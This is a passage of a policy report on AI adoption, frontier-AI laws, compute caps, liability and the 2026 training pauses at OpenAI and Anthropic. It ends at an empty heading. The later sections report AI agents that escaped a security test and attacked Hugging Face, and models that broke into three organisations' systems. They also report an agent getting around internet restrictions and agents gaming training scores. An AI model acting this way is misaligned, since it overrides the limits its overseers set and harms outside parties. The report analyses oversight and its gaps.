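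Other surveys produce much higher numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 percent of individuals in one American survey used generative AI for work in November 2025. A European Central Bank study found that around 70 percent of euro-area firms made some use of AI, but only 7 percent called their use significant, according to *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (Cyprus Mail, 2026). The consulting firm McKinsey found the highest share in its May and June survey of 1,719 people, presented in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026).

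| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, July 2026 | US employers of all sizes | any business function, past two weeks | 21.7% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | individuals in the US | generative AI for work | about 41% |
| European Central Bank, 2025 | about 6,000 euro-area firms | any level of use | about 70% |
| McKinsey, mid-2026 | people at all levels of organisations | regular use in at least one function | 89% |

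The McKinsey question is easy to answer yes to, since a respondent at a company with 50,000 employees need only know of one department that uses AI regularly. McKinsey also sells advice on AI. Its more demanding questions are more informative. Among respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion, 40 percent said their organisation was scaling up AI agents in at least one function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among respondents from smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 percent. The share of all respondents who saw any effect of AI on their organisation's operating profit was also unchanged, at 37 percent.

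### The reasons firms give

Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied 24 industries in 15 EU countries between 2021 and 2025. Nearly a fifth of firms said they did not use AI because it was a poor fit, meaning that they lacked the expertise or the data, their equipment was incompatible, or they had no use for it. About 10 percent mentioned legal uncertainty, privacy or ethics, and 4 percent mentioned cost. These categories overlap, since a firm that worries about the law may be worrying about what a lawsuit would cost.

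In the United States, the most common reason firms give for not using AI is that it seems irrelevant to their business. About 63 percent of North Carolina firms with no plans to use AI called it not applicable, the Independent Tribune reports. By contrast, in the EU figures in AI Council at BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, only 17.8 percent of firms called AI not useful, while 70.3 percent lacked expertise and 53.6 percent cited legal uncertainty.

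These results are compatible because the European firms had all considered using AI, while the American figure also includes firms that never had, such as a roofing company that has never thought about it. Legal doubts seem to matter mainly once a firm wants AI and starts to ask what could go wrong. If so, they may hold back more firms as more of them reach that stage. There is little sign of this so far. Cette and colleagues find that the statistical link between low adoption and legal, ethical or privacy concerns weakened over the period, while the link with poor fit grew stronger.

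Some laws that do not mention AI may still slow its adoption. In industries where workers change jobs often, firms adopted less AI in countries that make hiring and firing difficult, perhaps because they could not reorganise their staff around it. Adoption was also lower in industries that buy a lot from sectors sheltered from competition, such as energy and transport. These are correlations, but they fit Dourado's view that many old rules together hold the economy back.

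The pattern across American industries fits less well with the view that supervision and licensing are the main obstacle to adoption. In May 2026, 33.9 percent of firms in finance and insurance used AI, compared with only about 14 percent in retail, which is less heavily regulated. The highest share was 39.7 percent, in the information sector, which includes software publishing and needs few licences. Even there, about six in ten firms did not use AI, as the think tank EIG had also found the previous November. Banks might use even more AI if their regulators were less strict.

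Firms also abandon AI systems they have started to build or use. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build*, sort the reasons into six groups: ethical concerns, objections from the people affected, technical difficulties, internal politics, lack of resources, and law. They compare these with real cases from an incident database and a survey of practitioners. Many organisations stopped for reasons that had little to do with ethics, although researchers who write about responsible AI tend to stress the ethical ones. For example, a project can fail because the data are too poor or customers don't want it, without a regulator ever hearing of it.

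### A field without licences

Nobody needs a licence to write software, so its adoption data show how much friction remains without licensing rules. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the output of each developer who started using an AI tool with that of a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when AI tools were less common.

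The first generation of tools, autocomplete, suggests code as the developer types. The second writes and edits code alongside the developer, and the newest consists of agents that complete whole tasks alone. The table shows the combined effect of all three at successive stages of production.

| Stage | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
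| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues think human work is the bottleneck, because people still have to review changes and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, lower than any in the earlier growth examples. If coding and the later human work had equal weight, then under the formula from those examples, output could rise by at most 26 percent, however much code AI wrote.

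New apps have appeared faster since mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four. Either the extra apps are poor or people need time to find them.

The study leaves out most software that companies write for themselves, and it measures quality only indirectly. Developers may also adopt a tool just before a busy period, although Demirer and colleagues matched them on past activity and found no sign of different trends before adoption. These problems could not easily explain a drop from 180 to 30 percent. No regulator caused that drop, so a similar one in a licensed industry is not by itself evidence that licensing caused it.

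### Medicine and driverless cars

In 2025, 8.3 percent of American health care firms used AI, compared with 23.2 percent in information services, according to TechTarget. These figures probably come from the narrower question about using AI to produce goods or services. Within health care, use in outpatient clinics rose from 4.6 percent in 2023 to 8.7 percent in 2025, while use in nursing and residential homes reached only 4.5 percent. Periop Leader (2025) reports that the investigators left the reasons for these differences to future research.

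Approval times explain only part of the gap. The Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on most ordinary medical devices within 90 days of its own review time, though the studies beforehand can take much longer. In April 2018 it authorised the first AI system that detects a diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. Software that schedules appointments or drafts a doctor's notes usually needs no authorisation, so a clinic could have used AI in several ways for years without waiting for the regulator.

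Liability and habit probably matter more in such cases. A programmer who accepts faulty code usually has to fix a bug, whereas a doctor who accepts a faulty diagnosis may harm a patient and be sued, so doctors would have reason to check AI's work carefully even if no law required it. Much of the work in a nursing home is washing, feeding and lifting people, which a language model cannot do.

Driverless cars allow a cleaner comparison, because American states have different rules. In 2009, Google began the self-driving project that became Waymo. Arizona required few permits, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. California required separate permits for testing and for carrying passengers. In October 2018, Waymo received its first permit there to test without a driver, but it could not charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco until August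 2023.

Waymo needed more than fourteen years to reach paying customers in San Francisco, almost three years longer than in Phoenix. If California's rules caused that whole difference, they account for about a fifth of the time. The true share is probably smaller, since San Francisco's streets are harder to drive in than Phoenix's suburbs. Waymo needed the other eleven years even in Arizona, where the state government was permissive, and spent most of them making the cars reliable enough. Fear of lawsuits may have slowed Waymo in both states, so the comparison does not measure the effect of liability.

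No study measures exactly how much of the gap between sectors comes from rules, liability, custom, cost or unreliable models. The evidence suggests that rules cause less than half of the delay in most of the economy. They matter far more for tasks that the law reserves for people, such as prescribing drugs, which even a perfect model could not take over until the law changed. Better models would reduce most of the other obstacles, and perhaps also the political support for reserving those tasks.

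### What people refuse and what they use anyway

Many people say they don't want AI in certain roles. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2023, 60 percent of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. In a 2025 Pew survey, most Americans wanted AI kept out of religious advice and matchmaking, but were more open to using it to forecast the weather and develop medicines.

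If these preferences last, humans will keep doing some work even if no law requires it. But people object most strongly to AI in personal relationships and much less to AI in research, which is closer to the fastest routes to catastrophe.

People are often more willing to accept AI in practice than their survey answers suggest. In early 2025, the motoring organisation AAA found that about six in ten American drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car. That spring, Waymo was providing about 250,000 paid rides a week. Its passengers were mostly city residents who had chosen the service, so they were partly different people from those surveyed. Still, a minority of willing customers was enough to support the business, and their neighbours had to share the road with its cars.

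The same thing happens at work. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows that 18.9 percent of the state's businesses reported using AI, but 23.2 percent said their employees used it for work tasks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also finds that workers sometimes use AI where the firm has not formally adopted it. Employees may already be sending customer data to a chatbot at a firm that has never approved AI, and a rule that applies only to official deployments would not cover this.

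Unions can limit the use of AI and automation through enforceable contracts. The agreement that ended the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike bars studios from forcing writers to use AI and from using AI text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Writers may still use AI if the studio agrees. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went further and won a contract that bans fully automated port equipment until 2030. Such agreements protect particular jobs for a few years at a time, and only where workers are hard to replace.

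Professional norms are usually a weaker barrier to AI use. In 2024, the American Bar Association advised lawyers that they could use generative AI if they understood its limits, kept their clients' information confidential and checked its work as far as the task required. Professional services are among the heaviest users of AI despite such duties.

### Inside the developers

A company that uses its own model to write code or plan experiments doesn't need a medical licence or customers' agreement. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic added that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

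During roughly the same half-year, from January to July, the share of American firms that used AI at all rose by four percentage points. The two measures are very different, since one counts firms and the other rates pieces of work. But a change as large as Anthropic's would be extraordinary in how a typical hospital or bank works. Anthropic is also an unusually enthusiastic user, and its engineers understand the model and can adapt their work to it.

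All these figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. The company may gain from appearing far ahead, but it may also have reasons to understate how much it depends on AI, such as fear of new rules. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that the leading laboratories are best placed to track how far AI automates AI research. But competition and worries about regulation and reputation may make them reluctant to share what they find. Without their data, outsiders have to infer the extent of automation from indirect signs.

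A large share of the code does not imply an equally large gain in research. If Anthropic's engineers still wrote as much code as before, an 80 percent share for Claude would mean five times as much code in total. On GitHub, a much bigger increase in code produced only 30 percent more releases. The gap between code and output may be smaller in a laboratory, because experimental code needs no outside users and a computer can score many of the results. But experiments also need computing power, and people still have to choose which ones are worth running.

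Published measures of progress show no sustained doubling in speed either. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 figures. Claude's share of Anthropic's research grew most in the last six months of that period, so any effect on new models may not be visible yet. Progress could also look steady because AI assistance is only offsetting the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

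Cunningham and colleagues describe two feedback loops in AI research. In the first, existing algorithms make further improvements easier or harder to find. In the second, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. If the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1, progress keeps accelerating without extra staff or chips. Their rough estimate of the feedback from AI to AI research fell short of what this self-sustaining acceleration would need.

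Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 percent better algorithms raise the output of algorithmic research by 0.4 percent through the first loop. They also make models 0.5 percent more capable, and each percent of capability raises research output by 0.8 percent. The second loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the two loops total 0.8, so progress slows down unless the laboratory adds researchers or chips. If models become more useful in research, so that each percent of capability raises output by 1.3 percent, the total is 1.05 and progress speeds up without those additions. A moderate improvement in AI's usefulness to researchers could therefore turn slowing progress into accelerating progress. Any shortage of data, computing power or human judgement would weaken the second loop.

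Cunningham and colleagues list the facts that would settle how strong the loops are, including how fast the laboratories' algorithms improve, how research budgets are divided between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The companies could publish these numbers. Anthropic does publish the share of merged code written by AI, but that is a poor substitute.

A use rule affects this process mainly through lost revenue, and that effect is weak and slow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that regulation could keep humans in AI research even after machines can do it equally well and at the same cost, but such a rule would have to cover the laboratory's own work. At present, the habit that most slows AI inside a laboratory is probably that people check its work before accepting it, which also slows AI on GitHub. Unless a law or contract requires this check,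 the developer can drop it as soon as it trusts its models enough, or as soon as a rival does.

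## Laws in force: which of them reach the building of AI

Several laws already apply to how a developer uses its own unreleased models. They mainly require the developer to write down its precautions and report certain events. The table compares the main American and European laws with the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. None of them requires developers to get government permission before training a model.

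| Instrument | Whom it binds | Trigger | Training and internal use | Largest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | companies that supply such models | offering the model in the EU | partly | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | suppliers and users of AI | use in fields such as hiring or credit | no | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | December 2027 and August 2028 |
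| California SB 53 | developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | training with more than 10^26 operations | yes | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | as in California | as in California | yes | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | as in California | as in California | yes | $1 million, then $3 million | registration January 2027, frameworks and audits January 2028 |
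| White House accord | the six signatories | signing | through internal controls | none | September 2026 |

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they test models for dangerous capabilities and what they do about the results. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the framework must cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company and the risk that such a model gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, the developer must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law therefore covers a model that helps to build its successor, even if the developer never releases it to customers.

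The developer has to follow its framework but largely decides what goes into it. A company that set its danger threshold so high that no model reached it would probably still comply. It could also drop an inconvenient precaution, as long as it published the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have gone further. Before starting to train a model, developers would have needed the ability to shut it down completely.

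The core of New York's law is nearly the same as California's. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk and must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in the state's financial regulator will administer the law and can write rules to implement it. The office may consider additional reporting duties, so New York could require more information without passing a new law.

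New York and Illinois will also make large developers register. From January 2027, these developers will need a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in either state. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. A developer that fails to file it pays $1,000 a day.

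Only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lets auditors see unredacted documents and requires them to assess the developer's internal controls. Auditors cannot have a financial interest in the developer or charge a fee that depends on the result. They check whether the developer has followed its framework but not whether the framework is good enough, so an honest audit could find full compliance at a developer with weak precautions.

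The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. New York's original version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but legislators cut both limits to a tenth of that, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. California's legislators reduced the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Victims cannot sue under the New York or Illinois law. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that California's law lets certain employees sue if their company retaliates against them for reporting a danger. These employees may be the most likely source of information about what happens inside a laboratory.

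### Cases that the state laws miss

All three states define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit this definition because it doesn't happen in a single incident. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which would cover lawful military use.

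The revenue threshold leaves another gap. A laboratory that is funded by investors and sells nothing doesn't count as a large developer, however much computing power it has. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars on a plan to release no product before it had built a superintelligence. If such a company trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, it would have to report critical incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but it would not need a framework, quarterly summaries or audits. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a threshold based on research spending, which would close this gap.

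The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it looks. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, legislators limited some categories to incidents that cause harm. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so it would most plausibly count under a different category, which covers models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls. That category applies only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents were in a security test when they escaped, so lawyers could argue over whether the category applies.

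If it did apply, the deadlines would matter. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. Counting from that date, California's 15-day limit would have expired on 4 August and a 72-hour limit on 23 July. A report twelve days earlier could help victims greatly during a continuing attack, although Hugging Face had already disclosed this one.

### A lawsuit over testing

Older laws may cover some of what the new ones miss. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The legal grounds are public nuisance and unfair business practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

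These rules apply to businesses of every kind and don't depend on a computing threshold or a product release. If California wins, developers will have a legal reason to take care during testing, not just to document what they do. A court can also order a company to change its practices, which could matter more than a fine. But the case might take years, and it concerns an attack that caused visible trouble for another company. A nuisance suit over a dangerous model that had not yet harmed anybody would be much harder.

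Two days after the suit, California published recommendations for new legislation. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that they include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. The standards would address the main weakness of SB 53, because developers would no longer write all their own rules. Legislators have not yet enacted the recommendations.

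### The European Union's hold over the market

The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could be fined 3 percent of it, or $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the maximum for a first violation in New York. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, fine developers and order them to withdraw a model from the European market.

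A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which may be before training ends. But the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and people's rights are unaffected.

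It is unclear whether this exemption covers a model that does AI research. Suppose a Californian laboratory never sells model A but uses it to design model B, which it sells in Europe. The Commission could argue that A was essential to B. The laboratory could answer that its customers never use A and that B would work without it. If the laboratory sold neither model in Europe, the Commission would have little power over it. The threat of losing European sales works well against companies that want those sales, but would do little to deter a project that aims to reach superintelligence first.

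The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as selecting job applicants, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026. The delay weakens protection against biased or careless decisions. If it lets firms remove people from those decisions, it also weakens protection against gradual disempowerment. It has almost no effect on the risk of a takeover that starts in a laboratory.

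California's governor signed a law known as the No Robo Bosses Act in September 2026. It prohibits employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The law keeps humans involved in these decisions, but its value depends on whether managers do more than approve what the software recommends.

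### The accord and the federal government

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and *Forbes* reported that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord covers work inside the laboratory, where the EU's powers are weakest. But no court can enforce it, and a company that breaks it faces no penalty.

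State law could give such promises some force. If a company copied the accord's commitments into its frontier AI framework, California could fine it for breaking them. A company that publicly claimed to follow the accord while ignoring it might also violate laws against deceptive business practices. Both risks give a cautious legal department a reason to promise less.

In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so overriding one would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

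A federal law could also be stricter. DLA Piper (2026) reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have circulated a draft that would have the government license the auditors of large developers. Illinois will let developers satisfy its own law by following federal rules, provided those rules are at least substantially equivalent and include independent audits.

### Why chips and power are easier to inspect

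A government that wanted to limit training, rather than only receive reports about it, would probably start with hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized drive, and if someone copies it, the owner may never notice. But 100,000 advanced chips need a large building, cooling equipment and about 150 megawatts of power, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. Chips also can't be copied like files, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could count them as they leave the factory.

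American export controls are the main existing law on chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. The controls have clearly made computing power scarcer and more expensive there, but they have leaked in several ways:

- Nvidia designed slower chips that met the first rules, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used them to train a model that came close to the best American ones. The United States banned those chips a year after the first rules.
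- Smugglers ship chips through other countries. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had reached China illegally in 2024.
- Chinese companies can rent computing power in foreign data centres, because the controls mainly concern where the chips go and not who uses them.

The rules have also changed with politics. In April 2025, the Trump administration banned sales of one Nvidia chip to China. It allowed them again that summer, and in December it announced that it would permit sales of a much better chip in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Permission has not guaranteed sales, partly because the Chinese government has discouraged its companies from buying. HotHardware reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's forecast still included no revenue from Chinese data centres.

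Export controls slow the laboratories that are trying to catch up with the leaders. If an American laboratory is the first to build a dangerous system, the controls don't delay that system. They may still reduce the risk indirectly by giving the leading laboratories more time before a rival catches up, but only if those laboratories spend the time on safety, which no export rule requires.

### Caps on computing power

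A cap on computing power would bind the leaders too. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes legal limits on how much computation a developer may use to train a model and on how fast the model may run. Security features in the chips, similar to those in modern phones, would help enforce the limits. Aguirre thinks governments could verify compliance through the existing supply chain because so few companies make specialised AI chips. Neither the EU nor any of the three states has such a cap. The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations determine who has to file documents, and a company may exceed them by any amount.

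Better algorithms would gradually weaken a fixed cap on computation, as Erdil and Besiroglu warned. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three to six each year. To keep the same capability out of reach, legislators would have to lower a cap of 10^26 operations within three years to about 4 × 10^24 at the slower rate, or 5 × 10^23 at the faster one. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that small secret projects might benefit less from these improvements.

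The filing thresholds have the same problem. Starting by January 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53, but legislators don't have to follow its advice. Existing chips are also a problem for a cap, because those made without the security features would remain usable for years and their owners would have little reason to hand them in.

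### Electricity

In August 2026, Texas paused grid approvals, which affects data centres waiting for a connection but not those already running. Such limits are meant to protect the grid and other customers, but they also restrict access to electricity, which every large training run needs.

Suppose a pause leaves a laboratory with 20 percent less computing power than it had planned for the next year. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, research slows by about 11 percent, and the laboratory loses about five and a half weeks of progress. That is more than twice the 17 days a laboratory lost in the earlier example, when half its regulated customers left.

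The loss would be smaller if the laboratory could build in another state or generate its own electricity. xAI, for instance, installed gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis instead of waiting for grid power. The laboratory could also move computing power from customers to research, so that the shortage affected customers first.

Electricity rules may be more useful in an emergency. Under a 2025 Texas law, large new users of electricity must be able to reduce their consumption when the grid operator orders it in a crisis. The law is about blackouts, but the equipment needed to comply would also let the authorities shut down a data centre quickly if a model inside it were out of control. A shutdown would not help once the model had copied itself elsewhere.

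### Damages larger than the company

The prospect of paying damages can make a company careful even if no regulator knows what precautions it should take, because the company compares the cost of a precaution with the damages it expects to avoid. This works only if the company could pay the damages.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is developing a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 trillion. But the company can lose at most the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only 1 percent of that, or $10 billion. Suppose also that a precaution costing $20 billion would halve the risk.

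| | Everyone's expected loss | The company's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Without the precaution | $1,000 billion | $10 billion |
| With the precaution | $500 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected saving | $500 billion | $5 billion |

To society, the precaution is worth 25 times what it costs, but the company would lose $15 billion by taking it. If the possible harm were $500 billion instead, the company could pay all of it, so the precaution would save the company as much as it saves society. Liability can therefore work well for an ordinary hacking incident but fail completely for a global catastrophe. The company could weaken liability further by moving the risky work into a subsidiary with $10 billion in assets. The precaution would then save the subsidiary only $50 million. Courts sometimes make a parent company pay for its subsidiary, but usually only in cases of serious abuse.

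Managers and shareholders have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, since they would suffer from it too. They might still risk one if they thought the chance was much lower than 1 percent or that a competitor would take the same risk anyway. If a catastrophe killed everyone, no one could bring a lawsuit.

Compulsory insurance can help when a company is too small to pay for the harm it might do, as it does with car drivers. An insurer would have a reason to inspect a laboratory's security and charge careless developers more. But no insurer could cover a loss of $100 trillion, since the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, together hold less than $1 trillion in capital. A policy would need a much lower limit, and the insurer would have no more reason than the company to demand precautions against losses above it. Some insurers are limiting their cover even for ordinary AI risks.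 Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses excluding harm from generative AI to business policies.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay for catastrophic risk in advance, through punitive damages when a smaller accident shows they took such a risk. If there were 1,000 revealing accidents for every catastrophe of $100 trillion, each accident would have to cost the company $100 billion. That would be a powerful deterrent for a company worth $1 trillion. But the US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the actual loss. Under that guideline, a company whose accident did $10 million of damage would pay at most $90 million in punitive damages, so Weil's proposal would probably need new legislation.

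Aguirre suggests strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, with more limited systems exempt. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm even if it was not careless. This would not enable a company to pay $100 trillion, but it could influence what companies build. A developer might choose a narrower system over a highly autonomous one if it expected far fewer lawsuits and if the savings in legal costs outweighed what the autonomous system could earn.

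### Who may own property and sign contracts

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. An AI system there cannot own property, sign a contract in its own name or sue anybody. No American state treats AI systems as legal persons, so these laws mainly prevent courts and officials from starting to do so. In those three states, they also rule out the property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose for AI systems.

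However, a company can do all these things, and an AI system can run a company. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has described how somebody could set up a limited liability company, write into its founding agreement that it will do whatever a certain program decides, and then leave it without human members. Many states would dissolve such a company after 90 days without a member, but the founder could stay on as a member who never interferes. Wyoming has explicitly allowed software to manage certain companies since 2021.

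Denying AI systems personhood therefore does little to keep them from controlling property. The owner must still be a human or another legal person, who can in principle dismiss the AI system and take the money. That helps against gradual disempowerment only if owners intervene. A stronger rule would require each company run by an AI system to have a named person who is answerable for the company, has a duty to supervise the system, and has a working way to stop it.

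In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) doubts that such rules can keep up. He argues that an autonomous AI system is neither a legal person nor responsive to sanctions, so the distinction between legal and illegal behaviour doesn't apply to it. Part of this seems too strong. The law has long held owners responsible for things that are not legal persons, such as dangerous dogs and leaking dams. And in the experiments by Okamoto and colleagues, some models responded to the size of a fine, though the company would have paid it.

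Veitch's argument is more convincing where no owner can be found. He cites research on AI agents that can manage money and computing power on their own by running on blockchains, which are shared records that many computers maintain. American banks have to identify the people behind a company when it opens an account, so an AI-run company has to name at least one person. An agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet needs neither a company nor a bank. It could rent computing power from any provider that accepted the payment without asking who the customer was.

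## The pauses of 2026: what stopped AI developers, and for how long

American state laws on frontier AI do not let an official order a developer to stop training a model, but OpenAI and Anthropic still stopped some of their training in the summer and autumn of 2026. These pauses are useful evidence about development rules because they affected training and internal use, where a sudden takeover would most likely begin. The table lists them along with a government order from June and a cancelled release.

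| Developer and time | What stopped | Trigger | Length | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | foreign nationals' access to two models | the government's security concerns | 18 days | US Commerce Department |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | some training of models meant for release | the Hugging Face attack | 2 weeks | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | its largest planned training run | the attack, and the hacking ability of a new model | probably 39 days at most | OpenAI |
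| Anthropic, summer | training in higher-risk environments | break-ins at three organisations | several weeks | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, September | training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | an agent got around internet restrictions | 6 to 11 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, October | release of GPT-6.1 Astra | internal tests | cancelled | OpenAI |

### OpenAI's August pause

The August pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each. The model may run code or use other tools in these tasks, so a badly isolated training run can do damage outside the laboratory. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be able to hack well-protected systems without human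 help.

OpenAI paused its largest planned training run but continued smaller runs and tests, partly to check how the models behaved before it went ahead with the largest one. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. If the pause on the largest run began when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, it lasted 39 days.

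A written company policy explains part of this. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical at hacking and required its strictest security for all work with the model. Many Astra experiments had to wait until engineers moved them to better isolated computers, so the policy slowed work on the model before any customer had used it.

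But OpenAI wrote the rule, and its management decides how to apply it. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the change does not increase the overall risk. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said the government learned of the delay to Astra because OpenAI chose to tell it.

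According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company had also paused internal use of a model earlier in the summer. It had given some staff the model, which was trained to work on long tasks, and the model failed in ways that the usual tests had not caught. OpenAI used these failures to design new tests. No law required the pause, which is the kind of constraint most directly relevant to a takeover from inside a laboratory.

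### Anthropic's summer pause

In mid-August, Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued publicly that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

About two weeks later, the company disclosed its own pause. After its models broke into three organisations' systems, it had stopped outside tests of unreleased models' hacking ability and had briefly stopped its own tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had also stopped using higher-risk training environments for several weeks. An environment is a simulated setting, such as a computer network, in which a model practises its tasks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time the company announced the pause.

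The two statements are compatible, since a company can switch off some environments and still train its best models in others. However, some of the environments were probably already off while Anthropic was arguing that it did not need to slow down. The public found out only when the company chose to publish, which would be a serious problem for any agreement between developers to pause.

Both companies partly blamed their training environments for the trouble, according to Fortune (2026). Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in, thought that OpenAI's agents had been trying to get a high score rather than following a longer-term plan. If that is right, switching off the environments that reward such behaviour was sensible, and probably improved safety more per week of delay than halting all training would have.

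### The September pause

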